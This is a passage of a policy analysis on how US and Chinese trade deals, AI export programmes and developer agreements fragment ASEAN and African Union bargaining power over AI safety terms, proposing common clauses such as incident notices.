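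Malaysia's agreement is probably not in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments confirm they have completed their legal procedures, and it was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reported that the trade minister said in late November that tariff talks with Washington would continue into the first quarter of 2027. Malaysia had less reason to hurry after February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce.

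Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament in November 2025 that the country's trade agreement with the United States was non-binding and did not compromise sovereignty, according to The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025). His claim holds only until the agreement enters into force, because most of Malaysia's promises are worded as obligations, using "shall". Even before ratification, the text may influence officials, who will not want a new AI law to upset the tariff talks.

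Other ASEAN members are making their own deals. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, notes that Indonesia signed a similar agreement in February 2026. On November 17, Thailand's prime minister and President Trump announced in Manila that they had largely finished their trade agreement, three days after all 11 ASEAN members signed the bloc's digital economy agreement there. The announcement did not specify tariff rates, products or a starting date (Newsroom America, *US and Thailand Say Trade Talks 'Substantially Complete'*, 2026).

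The United States also sets different tariff rates for neighbouring countries, which gives each a reason to seek better terms than the others. In July, Malaysia faced a 10% tariff, lower than those on its regional rivals, but the advantage depended on promised reforms against forced labour (Yusof, 2026, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*). *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (The News International, 2026) reported that Vietnam was among the countries facing the highest potential costs when Washington announced new tariffs in November.

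These tariffs matter far more to ASEAN governments than anything a developer could offer. Malaysia sells roughly $50 billion of goods a year to the United States. If the tariff applied to all of these goods, one extra percentage point would cost about $500 million, within the range estimated earlier for Anthropic's yearly profit across ASEAN. Many electronics are exempt, so the cost would be lower, but few trade ministers would risk even $250 million for a rule on AI incidents.

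### American packages and declarations

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries where they hope to sell them. The department chooses which packages to support, and other federal agencies can help with loans and guarantees.

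A government that buys a package may find it hard to leave. If one group supplies a ministry's chips, cloud service and model, and an American agency has financed them, excluding the model could mean replacing much of the rest. Developers would therefore take the ministry's threats to exclude it less seriously. The security measures could protect the buyer against hackers, but the order doesn't give the buyer a right to see test results or receive incident notices.

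The State Department runs a separate initiative called Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and other AI inputs. It began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The Philippines joined in April and was promised a 4,000-acre industrial zone. Simanjuntak argues that separate trade deals gave the rest of Southeast Asia many of the same economic benefits without formal alignment with Washington.

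In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a wider statement on AI opportunity. They committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A developer could quote that statement to any signatory that later proposed a safety duty.

On November 15, ten countries went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). One group would deal with security and resilience, another with "pro-innovation" policy. The declaration mainly addresses theft, hostile control and supply disruptions, and its published summary doesn't mention model testing. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*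 (2026) adds that the declaration creates no binding export controls and that several European countries were expected to sign within days. On December 3, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still put the number of signatories at ten.

Singapore was the only ASEAN country to sign, and it gained no immediate exemption from the American chip rule that took effect four days later.

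### What China offers

China's main offers are cheap open-weight models, equipment and training. Huawei opened a cloud computing region in Egypt in 2024. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI processors, but withdrew the remarks about a day later, after American officials reacted. Malaysia had not yet signed its trade agreement with the United States, so pressure from one supplier's government can affect a country's choices even without a written promise.

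In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and eight more followed within weeks. Its priorities are building members' skills, matching suppliers with customers and supporting the United Nations, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that WAICO also aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Neither account mentions any requirement for Chinese developers to test their models or report accidents.

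WAICO is not fully operational. It had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Its membership already cuts across several regional blocs.

| Initiative | ASEAN | African Union | Gulf Cooperation Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica (June 2026) | Singapore, Philippines | None | Qatar, UAE |
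| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | Singapore | None | Qatar, UAE |
| WAICO (July 2026) | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia | Oman |

Thailand and Timor-Leste are in neither camp, and no ASEAN member is in both. Nigeria and Egypt have stayed out of WAICO, so the African Union's largest economies are split too. WAICO can admit intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the African Union or ASEAN could attend as a bloc and ask for the same safety terms for all its members.

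China may also gain more control over which countries get its technology. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover installing a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, app or programming interface. They would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

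A Kenyan start-up that sends requests to a Chinese company's servers would therefore notice no change. But the Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model in an Ethiopian government data centre, and Beijing could grant licences more readily when the customer is a friendly government. China says one aim of licensing is to prevent misuse, so a bloc might ask it to make safety testing a condition of a licence.

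### Developers' agreements with single governments

Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic is one of the clearest African examples of a separate national deal. Anthropic announced training, access to Claude for government software developers and 2,000 subscriptions for teachers, but did not mention sending Rwanda incident notices or safety test results. In 2025 Malaysia gave 445,000 civil servants access to Google's Gemini tools, and the publicity was also mostly about productivity.

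Single-country agreements can cover safety. Britain's memorandum with OpenAI, for example, provides for sharing technical information with the British AI Security Institute. The institute has experts who can use it, but Rwanda has no comparable team. A small government may not ask for test results that nobody on its staff could interpret, which is another reason to set up a shared institute early.

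The agreements with Rwanda and Malaysia gradually weaken a common position, because teachers and civil servants come to depend on a product that their government might later have to threaten to exclude. None of the agreements is known to forbid a common position.

African governments have seen a stronger version of this in health. From December 2025, the United States signed health funding agreements with individual countries, starting with Kenya, and sought quick access to samples and data on dangerous pathogens. At the time, African countries were negotiating together at the World Health Organization for a system in which companies that use such samples would share the resulting vaccines. Each country that agreed separately to supply samples left the group with less to bargain with. Zimbabwe turned down its American offer, giving up more than $300 million in proposed funding.

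### Align, keep a choice or build smaller coalitions

Some analysts think a government should openly choose one side and get good terms in return. Chatham House describes this as a bet that the chosen power will stay willing and able to provide access. It recommends a written agreement that guarantees access and states when either side may suspend it. It also recommends having enough domestic expertise to monitor the systems supplied. The approach is fast and suits countries with serious security threats.

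Malaysia's agreement with the United States shows how one-sided written terms can be. It sets out Malaysia's duties in detail, but on technology controls the United States promises only that it "may take such cooperation into account". The United States can still impose further tariffs, and either side can leave with 180 days' notice. A country that aligns with the United States should ask for firmer terms, such as warning before access to a model stops. India sought reassurance of this kind after the June suspension of Anthropic's models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a June 2026 order invites American developers to give their own government up to 30 days' access to models before release. Aligned countries could also ask for a summary of that government's safety findings.

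A second group prefers to keep a choice of suppliers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that countries should make their software and data portable, so that no supplier can halt an essential service. They would also work with Washington where their interests align and build some capacity of their own. The essay is mainly about Europe, Japan and South Korea, which can afford far more of this than Laos or Togo can. Chatham House also warns that combining several suppliers takes real technical skill and can make every supplier suspicious.

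Washington may make this position harder to maintain. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, telling countries that Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody outside the department seems to know whether it sent the letter. The obvious target was WAICO, which Kazakhstan had joined as well as Pax Silica, but the wording could also cover a project between, say, ASEAN and Europe.

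*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups of countries from different regions with complementary strengths. Its example is a supply chain for optical chip components that links French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies. Few African or Southeast Asian countries control anything as hard to replace as those components. Liu's suggestion that members could keep different laws, as long as these achieve equivalent security and accountability, is more useful for safety. Kenya, Singapore and Brazil could then accept one another's incident reports.

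However, such coalitions attract the members a bloc needs most. If Singapore's testers and Kenya's researchers spent their time on a group with Britain and Japan, ASEAN and the African Union would have fewer experts for their own work. The two blocs could reduce the loss by requiring members to share what they learn.

If safety were the only concern, keeping a choice of suppliers would probably be the best default, because it requires no promise that would stop a member from supporting a common rule. But members' interests differ too much for all of them to do this. In a 2026 survey cited by Simanjuntak, 76.8% of Filipino respondents said they would side with the United States over China if forced to choose, while 66.3% of Singaporean respondents said they would choose China. The Philippines has security reasons to align with the United States that no AI policy will outweigh.

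### Whether rivalry between suppliers helps

Competition between the United States and China could also strengthen a bloc, since both want partners and the bloc can turn to either one. Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN members could get better terms by acting together within Pax Silica than they would separately. One of her examples is a guarantee of notice before Washington restricts access to frontier models.

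She thinks ASEAN members are unlikely to bargain together. The bloc's new digital agreement came after several members had made their own deals. Indonesia and the Philippines produce most of the region's critical minerals, which gives them the most to offer and the strongest reason to negotiate alone.

Rivalry can also make safety harder to obtain. A supplier can win a contract by asking fewer questions and accepting fewer conditions, and a government that wants cheap computing may agree to this. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group in consultations before the UN's July meeting on AI to rank building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Both powers are offering to help governments build that capacity.

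A bloc can limit these divisions by asking American and Chinese suppliers for the same modest commitment. If every supplier to ASEAN governments has to send incident notices, neither OpenAI nor Alibaba loses business to the other by agreeing. The members could then compete for investment without weakening that requirement.

### Rules that members could set for themselves

The first useful rule would require members to notify the bloc before signing separate deals. The European Union adopted such a rule for energy after Russia had spent years negotiating gas deals with member states separately. Since 2017, members have had to show the European Commission any draft gas or oil agreement with an outside government before signing it. The Commission can give an opinion within 12 weeks, which the member must take into account, but the member can still sign.

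African leaders adopted a weaker rule for trade in 2018, when they decided that members seeking partnerships with outsiders should inform the African Union's Assembly and assure it that these would not undermine the single market. Kenya opened talks on a separate trade agreement with the United States in 2020 and faced no penalty. A notice rule for AI would probably work better if members had to disclose less. Other members could have 30 days to review only the clauses on exclusivity, safety and information sharing, while prices and tariffs stayed confidential.

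Putting the same minimum clauses in members' separate contracts would take less political effort. Each contract should include the 72-hour notice of incidents, let the government pass the developer's reports to the bloc's response team, and leave the government free to adopt any rule the bloc later agrees on.

The exemption for ASEAN services commitments in Malaysia's agreement with the United States is a precedent for that last clause. If Malaysia could get one exemption from Washington, Thailand could ask for a broader one before it signs. The clauses would also give small governments a reason to refuse worse terms, since officials could tell a developer that the bloc requires the clauses.

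Small members need a reason to keep to the rules. Suppose a developer offers Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste $2 million a year each in free services if they stay out of a common position. The other six ASEAN members could match the offer for $10 million a year, or about $1.7 million each. They could provide this support as computing time, places at a shared testing institute and help securing government systems, and withdraw it from any member that broke the agreement.

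Such a fund could compete with a developer's gifts, but it could not offset American tariffs. Governments facing tariffs will probably protect their exports, so a bloc should choose AI rules that Washington has little reason to punish. Requiring incident notices from American and Chinese companies alike would be a good choice, especially since American officials want to know when a Chinese model has caused damage.
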